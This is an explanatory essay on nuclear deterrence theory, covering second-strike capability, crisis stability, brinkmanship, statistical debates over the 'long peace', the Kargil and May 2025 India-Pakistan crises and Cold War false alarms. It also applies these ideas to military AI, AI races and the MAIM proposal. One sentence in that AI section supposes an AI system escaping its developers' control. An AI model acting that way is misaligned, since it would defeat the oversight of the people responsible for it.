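# Nuclear deterrence theory applied to AI-enabled conflict and catastrophe

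## What is deterrence, and what makes it stable?

Nuclear deterrence theory is the study of how the threat of nuclear retaliation can keep states from attacking one another. American economists, mathematicians and political scientists worked out most of it between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. Their ideas shaped the arsenals of the Cold War and the treaties that limited them. More recently, analysts have used the theory to think about artificial intelligence, which may change how nuclear forces work, become something states fight over, and cause disasters of its own.

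To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by making the act look worse than leaving things alone. *Grand strategy* (McCallion 2025), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, divides deterrence into the usual two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes an act unlikely to succeed, as when a country fortifies its border well enough that an invader expects to lose. Deterrence by punishment threatens to retaliate against whoever commits the act, even if the act succeeds. For example, a country that cannot hold its border may still be able to bomb the invader's cities. Nuclear deterrence has mostly relied on punishment because nobody has found a reliable way to stop a large nuclear attack from reaching its targets.

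A threat of punishment needs three things to work. The first is capability, the means to inflict the damage. The second is credibility, the degree to which the target believes that the threatener would carry out the threat. Nuclear threats are hard to make credible, because retaliating does not bring back a destroyed city, and retaliating on behalf of an ally may lead to the destruction of cities that were still standing. The third is assurance, the target's belief that it will be spared if it shows restraint. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat of massive destruction deters only if it comes with an implicit promise of no destruction when the adversary complies.

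McCallion complains that hawks tend to forget the assurance deterrence requires, which is that the other side will be safe if it holds back. This is an easy mistake to make because more and better weapons do add to capability. But if they also let their owner disarm the other side in a surprise attack, they weaken the assurance. Much of the theory of stability deals with this conflict between capability and assurance.

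### The ability to strike second

A nuclear power deters a surprise attack by being able to retaliate after absorbing it, which strategists call second-strike capability. Even a large force lacks this capability if a first strike could destroy it. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), then at RAND, made this argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, at a time when most commentators thought deterrence was automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons.

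The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that aggression would be folly for the Soviet Union even if it had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers were spread over ten sites in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by the Soviet arsenal.

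A retaliatory force must also do more than survive an attack. It has to get through years of peace without ruinous cost or accident, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. If the chances are independent, a weapon with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the last five steps has only about a 33% chance of succeeding at all of them. A design that does well at one step often does badly at another. Missile submarines, for example, hide well, but in 1958 getting an order through to them was a severe problem.

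Buying more of everything did not help much either. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, might cost $500 million over five years, but a single missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it if it was unprotected. Even after allowing for missiles that fail or miss, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

Wohlstetter thought that people used the word "extinction" too freely, and that an attacker would not necessarily face ruin. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If Soviet leaders could expect to keep their losses below that figure, and if waiting looked dangerous because a smaller war was going badly or a revolt was spreading through their satellite states, a surprise attack might seem the smaller risk. On this account, deterrence depends on how leaders compare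 the risks of attacking and waiting, so it can fail because waiting has become more dangerous.

Wohlstetter compared unstable deterrence to a gunfight in a Western. Whoever shoots first survives, so each man has to try to shoot first, even if he would rather not fight. If both could count on living long enough to return fire, neither would gain by shooting first.

He also saw that keeping bombers on alert, dispersing them and moving them about protect a force against deliberate attack, but each somewhat raises the chance of a war that nobody intended. Careful design can lessen this trade-off. Under the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, bombers that took off on an uncertain warning turned back unless they received a specific order to go on. A bomber whose radio failed during a false alarm would therefore come home, whereas under a rule of "continue unless recalled" it would have flown on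 and could have started a war.

Wohlstetter published his one-in-a-million figure without showing how he calculated it, and strategists argued for decades about how delicate the balance was. The distinction between striking first and striking second has held up better than the numbers. Both superpowers eventually built forces, above all submarines, that no surprise attack could wipe out. That produced mutual assured destruction (MAD), a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. A state can be in this condition without having chosen it. Some planners tried to escape it through counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems, hoping to limit the damage from any weapons that survived.

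### The fear of being struck first

Fear alone could start a war that neither side wants. Schelling introduces this problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

A small calculation shows when this fear becomes a reason to attack. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Let peace be worth 0 to each side. If one side strikes first, it loses 40, because it destroys many of the enemy's weapons but not all, and the other side loses 100. If both strike at once, each loses 70. Let *p* be one side's estimate of the probability that the other is about to strike.

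- Waiting is worth −100*p*.
- Striking is worth −40(1 − *p*) − 70*p*, which comes to −40 − 30*p*.

The two are equal when 70*p* = 40, or *p* ≈ 0.57. A side that puts the chance of attack above 57% does better by striking, even though it would much prefer peace.

If both sides have protected forces, in submarines or hardened silos, a first strike no longer disarms the other side, so the attacker loses 90. In a simultaneous exchange each side loses 95, and a side that is struck first still loses 100. Waiting is worth −100*p*, as before, and striking is worth −90 − 5*p*, so the break-even value of *p* moves to 90/95, or about 95%.

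| Outcome for one side | Exposed forces | Protected forces |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strikes | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes first | −40 | −90 |
| Both strike at once | −70 | −95 |
| The rival strikes first | −100 | −100 |
| Chance of attack above which striking pays | 57% | 95% |

Being struck first is as bad in the second column as in the first, but shooting first is now barely better than being struck. Schelling's general rule, given in a footnote, is that attacking is the better choice once the odds of an enemy attack, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack. That ratio is 40 to 30 with exposed forces and 90 to 5 with protected forces.

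Strategists call this crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. It matters most when the evidence of an attack is poor. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Daniel Ellsberg (1960) called the break-even probability the "critical risk" and warned that if it is low, even a highly ambiguous sign of attack, which any warning system occasionally produces, could make a strike look rational. His version gives a strike the same value whether or not the enemy is also attacking, so with these numbers the thresholds would be 40% for exposed forces and 90% for protected ones. The exact figures depend on how one sets up the table, but the threshold is lower for exposed forces either way.

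Ellsberg's scheme also covers Wohlstetter's worry that peace could become less tolerable. Suppose one side is losing a limited war, and the value of continuing without a nuclear strike falls from 0 to −30. With exposed forces, the threshold for striking first drops from 57% to 25%. With protected forces, it drops only from 95% to about 92%. A secure arsenal therefore makes the balance less sensitive to political defeats, which arms planners cannot rule out, as well as to false alarms.

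Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small chance of attack grows as each side worries about the other's worry. In his basic model, the chance either stays at its starting level or jumps to certainty. Each side has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking for no good reason, for example through madness or a mechanical fault. With the exposed-forces numbers, if each side's chance is 50%, neither should choose to attack. If one side's chance rises to 60%, the other should strike in self-defence. The first side can foresee this, so it strikes as well, and war is certain.

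If each side is sure that the other will strike, both should strike, even when neither has any chance of going mad. Schelling ruled this outcome out by assuming that two rational players will choose mutual restraint if both see that it is best for both. He called this a fairly modest demand, but admitted that it becomes questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. Governments in a crisis may find it more demanding, because they have to trust each other's reasoning as well as their own.

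The model also implies, oddly, that a state can be safer if it is worse at surprising its enemy. Schelling compared the rivals to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on the firm's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, a rich state might want to pay to improve its rival's warning system, since a rival with better warning is less likely to launch an attack over a false alarm.

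### Which weapons make matters worse?

Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more or newer weapons. It differs from crisis stability, and it does not always require small arsenals. In Schelling's example of a missile duel, each missile has a 50% chance of destroying one enemy missile, and a state needs about 100 surviving missiles to deter its rival. To leave the state with fewer than 100, an attacker must fire just over 200 missiles if the state starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. A few dozen hidden missiles could therefore be decisive when arsenals are small, but when they are large, a state must cheat on an enormous scale to gain an advantage, and neither side needs to panic when it falls a little behind.

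Schelling thought the example too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. It assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, without checking which targets are already gone, and it leaves out the added harm of the larger war that larger arsenals make possible. But it does show that the number of weapons is a poor guide to stability. How easily an enemy can destroy those weapons and which targets the weapons can destroy both matter more.

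The missiles the United States was then preparing to place in Europe, Thor and Jupiter, did badly on both counts. Their sites were fixed, unprotected and close to the Soviet Union. They would probably not have survived a Soviet attack, so they added little to retaliation, but they would have been very useful in an American first strike. On Ellsberg's analysis, this lowers the critical risk on both sides, because Soviet leaders have more to fear from waiting and American leaders have more to gain from striking first. Each government might still believe it was only defending itself. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look to another state like preparations for attack, and the other state arms in response.

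### Threats that leave something to chance

Protected nuclear forces on both sides make a surprise attack pointless. The stability–instability paradox is the claim that this stable nuclear balance also makes smaller conflicts safer to start. Since a nuclear war would destroy both countries, a state might seize a piece of territory and bet that its rival will not start one to get it back. The bet may go wrong, because the side losing the smaller war has a reason to use nuclear weapons, where it is still its rival's equal.

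Schelling argued that a state can threaten a risk of war instead of certain war. If a driver tells an armed hitchhiker, "Throw the gun out or I will kill us both," the threat is hard to believe. Pressing the accelerator to the floor is easier to believe, because the danger is already there and grows until the hitchhiker gives in. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the threat would fail because the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never go that fast.

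Suppose a state in a dispute would lose 10 by yielding and 1,000 in a nuclear disaster. No one will believe that it would choose disaster to avoid losing 10. But a 1% chance of disaster is an expected loss of 10, so the state does better to run a risk below 1% than to yield, if running that risk will make the rival yield. If the rival would lose only 5 by yielding, it should give way once the risk passes 0.5%. The first state can still hold out until the risk reaches 1%, even though a nuclear disaster would hurt both equally.

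A state can threaten its rival by creating a risk of war that it does not fully control. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance, and he called its deliberate use brinkmanship. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip by accident and drag along whoever is roped to him. War can start without anyone intending it, through a false alarm, a local commander's actions, a misread signal or a government's poor decision in the middle of the night. The risk of accident is therefore part of how the threat works. If a state removed every chance of losing control, it would have only threats that it would have to carry out deliberately, and its rival might well not believe them.

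The calculation depends on figures that nobody has. Schelling said that the odds are a matter of judgment, and two governments can judge them differently. Surviving a crisis is not good evidence that the risk was small, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette is not. The result also depends on the number assigned to disaster. If that number is 1,000,000, the tolerable risk falls from 1% to 0.001%, which is perhaps too small for any government to aim at. If both sides have equal stakes and each expects the other to give way, they run the risk without settling anything.

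*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* emphasizes the tension between Schelling's advice on stability and his advice on coercion. In a book with Morton Halperin, he argued that the superpowers should accept their vulnerability to each other and use arms control to reduce the danger of an unwanted war. At about the same time, in July 1961, he wrote a memo advising President Kennedy on the crisis over West Berlin, the Western-held enclave inside East Germany. He argued that any nuclear use should aim to raise the risk for the Soviet Union, and that destroying the target was incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that this could lead to escalation. If the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until one side decided that the real advantage lay in a full first strike.

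Nitze's objection is strong, and the two models together suggest how far it applies. Brinkmanship works by raising the probability of war. If forces are exposed and the threshold is 57%, a dangerous manoeuvre might push one side's fears past it. Secure forces raise the threshold to 95%, which leaves more room to bluff and make mistakes. This makes brinkmanship survivable, but may also make it more tempting. Strategists have never settled on a definition of "strategic stability", which they use loosely to mean the absence of pressure to strike first, and often the absence of an arms race as well.

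### Where AI enters

In the debate over AI, superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research, planning and weapons design. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. Some analysts expect whoever first builds a superintelligence to gain such a lead, but that is a conjecture about technology and politics and does not follow from the definition of superintelligence.

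Deterrence theory applies quite differently to three separate dangers that people often group together as "AI risk." One arises when states put AI into their military forces. The theory applies almost directly to this danger, because AI could change the entries in the table above. If AI helped an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles, protected forces would become exposed and the threshold would fall. If it were used in warning and command, it could raise or lower the estimate of *p* that a frightened government acts on, and leave less time to check it.

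A race between states to build the strongest AI is another danger, mainly because a state may attack a rival that it expects will soon be too strong to resist. Strategists call this a preventive attack, as distinct from a preemptive attack, which answers an attack believed to be imminent. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage is like the state in the earlier example, for which the value of peace fell from 0 to −30, except that the value may fall even further. Under one proposed remedy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter such bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. MAIM takes its name and some of its logic from MAD, though threatening a half-built AI system is very different from threatening a city.

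The remaining danger is a catastrophe that involves no war between states. A terrorist group might use AI to make a pathogen, or an AI system might escape its developers' control. Deterrence works only on someone who can understand a threat, has something to lose, and can be identified afterwards. A government usually meets those conditions. A small group whose members want to die for their cause may not, and it is an open question whether an AI system could. Nobody chooses an accident, so a threat can deter only the people who choose to run the risk of one.

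## Did nuclear deterrence prevent wars?

The great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years up to 1945 and have fought none since. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" in a 1986 article of that name and gave nuclear weapons much of the credit. He also credited the existence of only two superpowers, their few direct dealings with each other, and spy satellites, which made it hard to prepare an attack in secret.

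Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, gave nuclear weapons nearly all the credit for preventing war. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that wars often start because leaders misjudge how the fighting will go. A government that faces only conventional forces can persuade itself that it will win quickly and with few losses. If it faces nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, it can easily see that gaining a province is not worth losing its own cities. Waltz concluded that the world might be safer if more states acquired nuclear weapons, provided they did so slowly.

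If Waltz is right, deterrence has bought something enormous. The trouble is that nobody can run the years since 1945 again without the bomb.

### Would the peace have held anyway?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that leaders who had lived through the Second World War did not need hydrogen bombs to deter them from a third. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from a fifth-floor one. The first is more frightening, but people who want to live do neither. Mueller added that both superpowers were fairly content with what they had gained by 1945, and that Soviet doctrine relied more on revolution than on invasion.

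But Europeans remembered the First World War vividly in 1939, and the memory restrained Britain and France more than Germany. Wohlstetter's point that the Soviet Union had recovered from its losses in the Second World War also weakens Mueller's argument. Some leaders may conclude that even a terrible war is survivable, and they are the ones who most need to be deterred.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), treated the long peace as part of a much older decline in violence, which he attributed to empathy, self-control and moral norms. The historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman disagreed in *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015). He distinguished a "coercive peace", which rests on fear of escalation, from a "normative peace", in which states have come to reject war. He accepted that both could be at work, but thought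 Pinker had dismissed the coercive peace on poor evidence.

Pinker pointed out that British nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. Freedman, who wrote the official history of that campaign, replied that Argentina's rulers did not expect any military response. Britain had not tried to deter them because it did not realise that they needed deterring, so the invasion was not a case of a deterrent threat failing. Deterrence works if it prevents some wars or keeps them small, and a list of wars that happened cannot settle whether it did.

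Freedman also doubted that norms alone could ensure restraint. The Second World War began with restraints on chemical weapons, attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, and only the one on chemical weapons held. Deterrence may partly explain why it held, since both sides had chemical weapons to retaliate with.

Trade and alliances are the other common explanations for why the major powers avoided war. Trade gives partners more to lose from fighting, which may help explain the peace between France and Germany, but the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little. Because of alliances, each superpower knew which countries it could not attack without starting a wider war. But NATO's promise to defend Western Europe rested partly on American nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate the alliance's effect from that of nuclear deterrence.

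### Counting wars that did not happen

Political scientists have tried to answer this question with statistics. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states year by year, according to whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. It found that war was far less likely when both states had them, but that war and lesser military disputes were both more likely when only one did.

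Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question with different methods and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They contrast this with earlier work that estimated such pairs to be about 2.7 million times less likely to do so. That estimate is not credible. Numbers this extreme typically appear when a group in the data contains no wars, because the statistical model can always fit a little better by making the effect a little larger. It therefore matters a great deal whether the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil is counted as a war, since counting it raises the number of wars in the group from zero to one.

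"Not significantly less likely" is also a weak finding, because the data are consistent with both no difference and a large one. In a 2013 LSE post, Bell and Miller reported little evidence of a strong and universal deterrent effect, but left open the possibility that nuclear weapons deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

The absence of a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union is weak evidence that nuclear deterrence worked, as a rough calculation shows. Both were nuclear powers for 42 years, from 1949 to 1991. If two hostile great powers without nuclear weapons would fight once every 50 years on average, with the same chance each year, the probability of 42 years without a war is e^(−42/50), or about 43%. If they would fight once every 25 years, it is still about 19%. The probability falls below 5% only if they would fight about once every 14 years or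 more often.

Adding more pairs of states to the data is only of limited help. Britain and France have both had nuclear weapons since 1960, and each peaceful year between them counts as a success for deterrence, even though they would probably have stayed at peace anyway. States also often build nuclear weapons when they have dangerous enemies, which biases the data the other way. Researchers try to adjust for such differences, but their results depend on how they do it. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed Bell and Miller's evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive. He found that this result depended heavily on treating very different pairs of states alike. With other methods it weakened, and other states appeared less likely to start military disputes with nuclear powers.

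Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, asked whether the long peace needs an explanation. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), he used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build models in which the underlying risk of war never changes. In these models, wars break out at a steady average rate, and most are small but a few are very large. Quiet periods like the one after 1945 were not unusual in his simulations, and neither were violent ones like the years before it. He calculated that the quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

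Clauset's result would hold whether or not something changed in 1945, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that nothing did. A test that needs another century of peace to detect an improvement will miss most real improvements. The result does show that the long peace alone is poor evidence for any theory of its cause.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He separated how often states use force from how deadly their wars become. The rate at which states started conflicts fell only around the end of the Cold War, and he found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow once they began. These findings are hard to reconcile with Pinker's account of a long decline. They also fit poorly with the claim that nuclear weapons calmed world politics in general, since those weapons had existed for four decades before the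 rate fell. They are less of a problem for the narrower claim that nuclear weapons prevent major wars between the states that own them, because such wars are a tiny part of Braumoeller's data.

Even a perfect test of whether peace between the major powers was luck could not decide between Waltz, who credits nuclear weapons, and Mueller, who credits the memory of the Second World War. Both causes date from 1945, and both theories predict the peace that followed.

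### Smaller wars under the nuclear ceiling

The stability–instability paradox holds that a stable nuclear balance makes smaller conflicts safer to start, which gives researchers a more specific claim to test. Glenn Snyder set out the paradox in his 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". He also recognized the opposite argument, that fear of a small war growing might deter a state from starting it.

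Trager (2024) formalized the paradox in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. In his model, conventional war is much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This implies that the secure forces recommended by Wohlstetter and Schelling, by reducing that incentive, also remove one of the reasons not to fight a smaller war.

Statistical studies disagree here too. Rauchhaus thought his findings supported the paradox, but Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less belligerent at low levels. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier results were mixed because the studies overlooked indirect conflict, which they find is significantly more likely between nuclear states. This fits the Cold War, when the superpowers armed opposite sides in Asia, Africa and Latin America.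 Deterrence may therefore have shifted some violence from the superpowers to other countries.

The Kargil conflict of 1999 is the usual test case. Early that year, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India fought to retake the heights, but its government forbade the air force to cross the line. The fighting ended in July, after President Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister to withdraw.

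Both halves of the paradox seem to appear in the 1999 Kargil war. Pakistan started a small war that it might not have risked without nuclear weapons, and India kept it small. In 1965, before either country had the bomb, India responded to Pakistani infiltrators in Kashmir by sending its army across the international border towards Lahore. But India had other reasons for restraint in 1999. It wanted foreign sympathy, and it was winning without crossing the Line of Control.

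It is also unclear whether stability emboldened Pakistan. In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), S. Paul Kapur argued for nearly the reverse of Snyder's mechanism. Pakistan, the weaker side in a conventional war, relied on India's fear that a larger war might go nuclear. On Kapur's account, the danger of escalation protected Pakistan's gamble, so a safer nuclear balance would have made the gamble less attractive.

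The fighting of May 2025 looks more like what Snyder described, with India in the bolder role. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) reconstructs what followed. On 7 May, India struck nine sites, including two in the heartland of Pakistani Punjab. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. Both sides also attacked with drones. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died before the ceasefire on 10 May.

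*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls the crisis the most severe confrontation between the two countries since their 1971 war. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst direct violence between them since the Kargil war, which killed far more people but was fought with weapons of much shorter reach.

Both governments held back in ways that put them at a disadvantage. India hit no Pakistani military targets, including air defences, in its opening strikes, and Clary thinks this may have contributed to its loss of several aircraft that day. He found no evidence that either side's pilots entered the other's airspace, and neither army tried to seize territory permanently.

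McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from India and Pakistan. She concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control escalation, and that this belief led them to take greater risks with conventional weapons. Her interviews are closer to direct evidence for the stability-instability paradox than any regression, because they concern what people thought they were doing. But they took place after a crisis had ended well, which may have made it look more controllable than it was. Indian and Pakistani interviewees also disagreed about how weak the incentives for first use had been.

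The Indian and Pakistani governments also sometimes misread each other. Pakistan publicly denied the drone raid that India reported on the night of 7 May, so India's reply the next morning looked to the Pakistani public like fresh aggression. The United States had meant to stay out, but stepped in after what officials described to CNN as "alarming intelligence". If outsiders have to help contain a conflict, nuclear weapons limit escalation less dependably than the theory suggests.

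India's responses to attacks that it blamed on Pakistan have also escalated. It sent raiders across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and fired missiles deep into Punjab in 2025. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* takes this as a sign that the paradox still matters in South Asia. Supporters of deterrence can argue that nuclear weapons kept every one of these clashes short of a full war, while critics can argue that each clash that ended safely made it easier to escalate further in the next.

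### Why nuclear rivals still paid for large armies

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact spent heavily on tanks and troops for a war with each other, which is odd if nuclear weapons made war between their owners unthinkable. In the *International Organization* article *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) explains this spending with a model that builds on Schelling's idea of a risk nobody fully controls.

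A defender first decides how large a conventional force to build. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something from the defender, who decides whether to fight or give in. Neither side cares enough about the prize to launch a nuclear strike deliberately. But an accident or a mistake could turn a war nuclear, and the longer the war lasts, the more chances there are for one. Evenly matched armies fight the longest, so their wars carry the most nuclear risk.

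Deterrence works only if the challenger expects to be worse off by fighting and the defender is willing to fight. Nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides, so it discourages the challenger from attacking but also makes the defender less willing to fight.

Schram turns this into two thresholds for the defender's chance of winning the conventional war. If both sides have the same stakes and costs, they are:

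- To put off the challenger, the defender needs at least α*v*/(*c* + *nN*).
- To be willing to fight, it needs at least 1 − α*v*/(*c* + *nN*).

Here *v* is the value of the prize, *c* is the cost of fighting per unit of time, *N* is the loss in a nuclear exchange, *n* is the rate at which a war turns nuclear by accident, and α reflects how quickly conventional wars reach a decision. As an invented example, suppose α is 1, *c* is 10, *N* is 1,000, and *n* rises from 0 to 0.005.

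| Chance of winning the defender needs | No nuclear risk | Some nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable prize (*v* = 8), to put off the challenger | 80% | 53% |
| Valuable prize, to be willing to fight | 20% | 47% |
| Minor prize (*v* = 4), to put off the challenger | 40% | 27% |
| Minor prize, to be willing to fight | 60% | 73% |

The defender has to meet the higher threshold of each pair. When the prize is valuable, nuclear risk reduces the force the defender needs from enough for an 80% chance of winning to enough for a 53% chance. Nuclear risk raises the requirement from 60% to 73% when the prize is minor, because the challenger can bet that the defender will not think the prize worth the danger.

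Both superpowers valued West Germany highly, so nuclear risk probably let the West defend it with a smaller army than it would otherwise have needed, though still a large one. In parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America where both sides cared less, nuclear risk made it harder to believe American promises to fight, and more troops were a way to make those promises credible again. This helps explain why President Eisenhower had trouble substituting nuclear threats for soldiers, and why the Kennedy administration then expanded conventional forces.

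States also have a reason to end wars fast. Schram's main example is the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when 30,000 troops crushed a revolution in about eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans possibly "did not have time" to intervene. Similarly, when India removed Kashmir's autonomy in 2019, it first sent in at least 40,000 more soldiers and police, which left Pakistan little room to respond.

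These examples are suggestive at best. As Schram admits, the Soviet Union had many reasons to end a revolution quickly. His model also allows for restraint in some conditions and overwhelming force in others, so one can fit it to many cases after the fact. Robert Powell, whose earlier model Schram builds on, assumed that more force always brings more nuclear risk. Powell's model explains Kargil well but Hungary badly. The disagreement matters in practice because a large, fast deployment can reduce nuclear risk in Schram's model but always raises it in Powell's.

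Schram also finds that nuclear risk makes war less common, which supports the idea of a nuclear peace. But in his model, some of that peace comes from defenders who give in. Counting the absence of war as the benefit of deterrence therefore includes cases where one side took what it wanted and the other let it keep it, as well as cases where nobody attacked.

### How much may a supporter claim?

The safest claim is that when nuclear powers confront each other directly, their leaders avoid steps that would otherwise be tempting. The war in Ukraine has offered some of the best recent evidence. D'Ambruoso (2023), in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, pointed out that Russia had avoided attacking NATO's supply lines at their sources, even though those supplies were slowing and sometimes reversing its invasion. NATO had also avoided fighting Russia directly. Ukraine had neither nuclear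 weapons nor a nuclear ally, so the invasion itself was not a failure of nuclear deterrence, but it shows how narrow the protection is.

This caution more likely than not prevented wars or stopped them from growing, given India's different responses in 1965 and 1999 and what participants said about 2025. The statistical studies don't confirm this, but they aren't strong evidence against it either.

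The boldest claim is that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. Their expected benefit depends almost entirely on how likely such a war was without them. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people. If nuclear weapons cut the chance of another war on that scale from 40% to 10% over the Cold War, they saved 18 million lives in expectation. If Mueller is right and the chance was only 3% without them, cutting it to 1% saved 1.2 million. The net benefit is either figure minus the deaths in any smaller and indirect wars that nuclear weapons made more likely. No data set can show whether the starting risk was 40% or 3%, so a supporter who claims the larger benefit has to defend the larger risk on historical grounds.

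## What does that stability cost in risk of catastrophe?

Nuclear weapons deter only while their owners are ready to use them, and that readiness means someone may use them by mistake. The main downside of deterrence is therefore a tail risk, a small chance of an outcome so bad that it can account for most of the expected harm. In most years this risk causes no harm, so the direct evidence about it consists of crises and false alarms that ended safely.

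### Close calls

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 began when an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. Its most dangerous day was probably 27 October. A Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the island without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Another U-2 lost its way near the North Pole and strayed over Soviet territory, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles took off to escort it home. In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped small charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board later said that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, before other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him. Other veterans doubt that he came so close to firing.

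*Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* traces some of the dangerous moments in the Cuban Missile Crisis to incomplete information, others to subordinates who acted wrongly, and others to missteps. President Kennedy put the risk of war between one in three and one in two, as Rendall (2007) notes in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training tape had got into the live warning system. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

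On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe it. The popular claim that he saved the world leaves out these later decisions.

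Minor alarms were common in the American warning system, which Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) describe in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. When one type of sensor reported a possible attack, officers held a Missile Display Conference. If a second type seemed to confirm it, they called a Threat Assessment Conference, the level the 1979 alarm reached. Only a Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president to decide whether to launch before the enemy's missiles landed. For 1977 to 1983, the paper uses figures that total 999 false alarms at the lowest level, six at the middle level and effectively none at the top.

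### Skill or luck?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and compared it with the more hopeful theory that backup systems, constant training and learning from mistakes can make even very dangerous operations reliable.

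Sagan found that backups could create new dangers. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and officers in Colorado would have seen what they expected to see in a Soviet attack. Learning from mistakes also had limits. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD moved its testing to a separate site, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced two more false alarms.

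The natural reply is that the safeguards worked every time. On this view, sensors and computers will always fail sometimes, and a system is safe if people catch the failures before they cause harm. A thousand low-level alarms without a launch would then be a good record.

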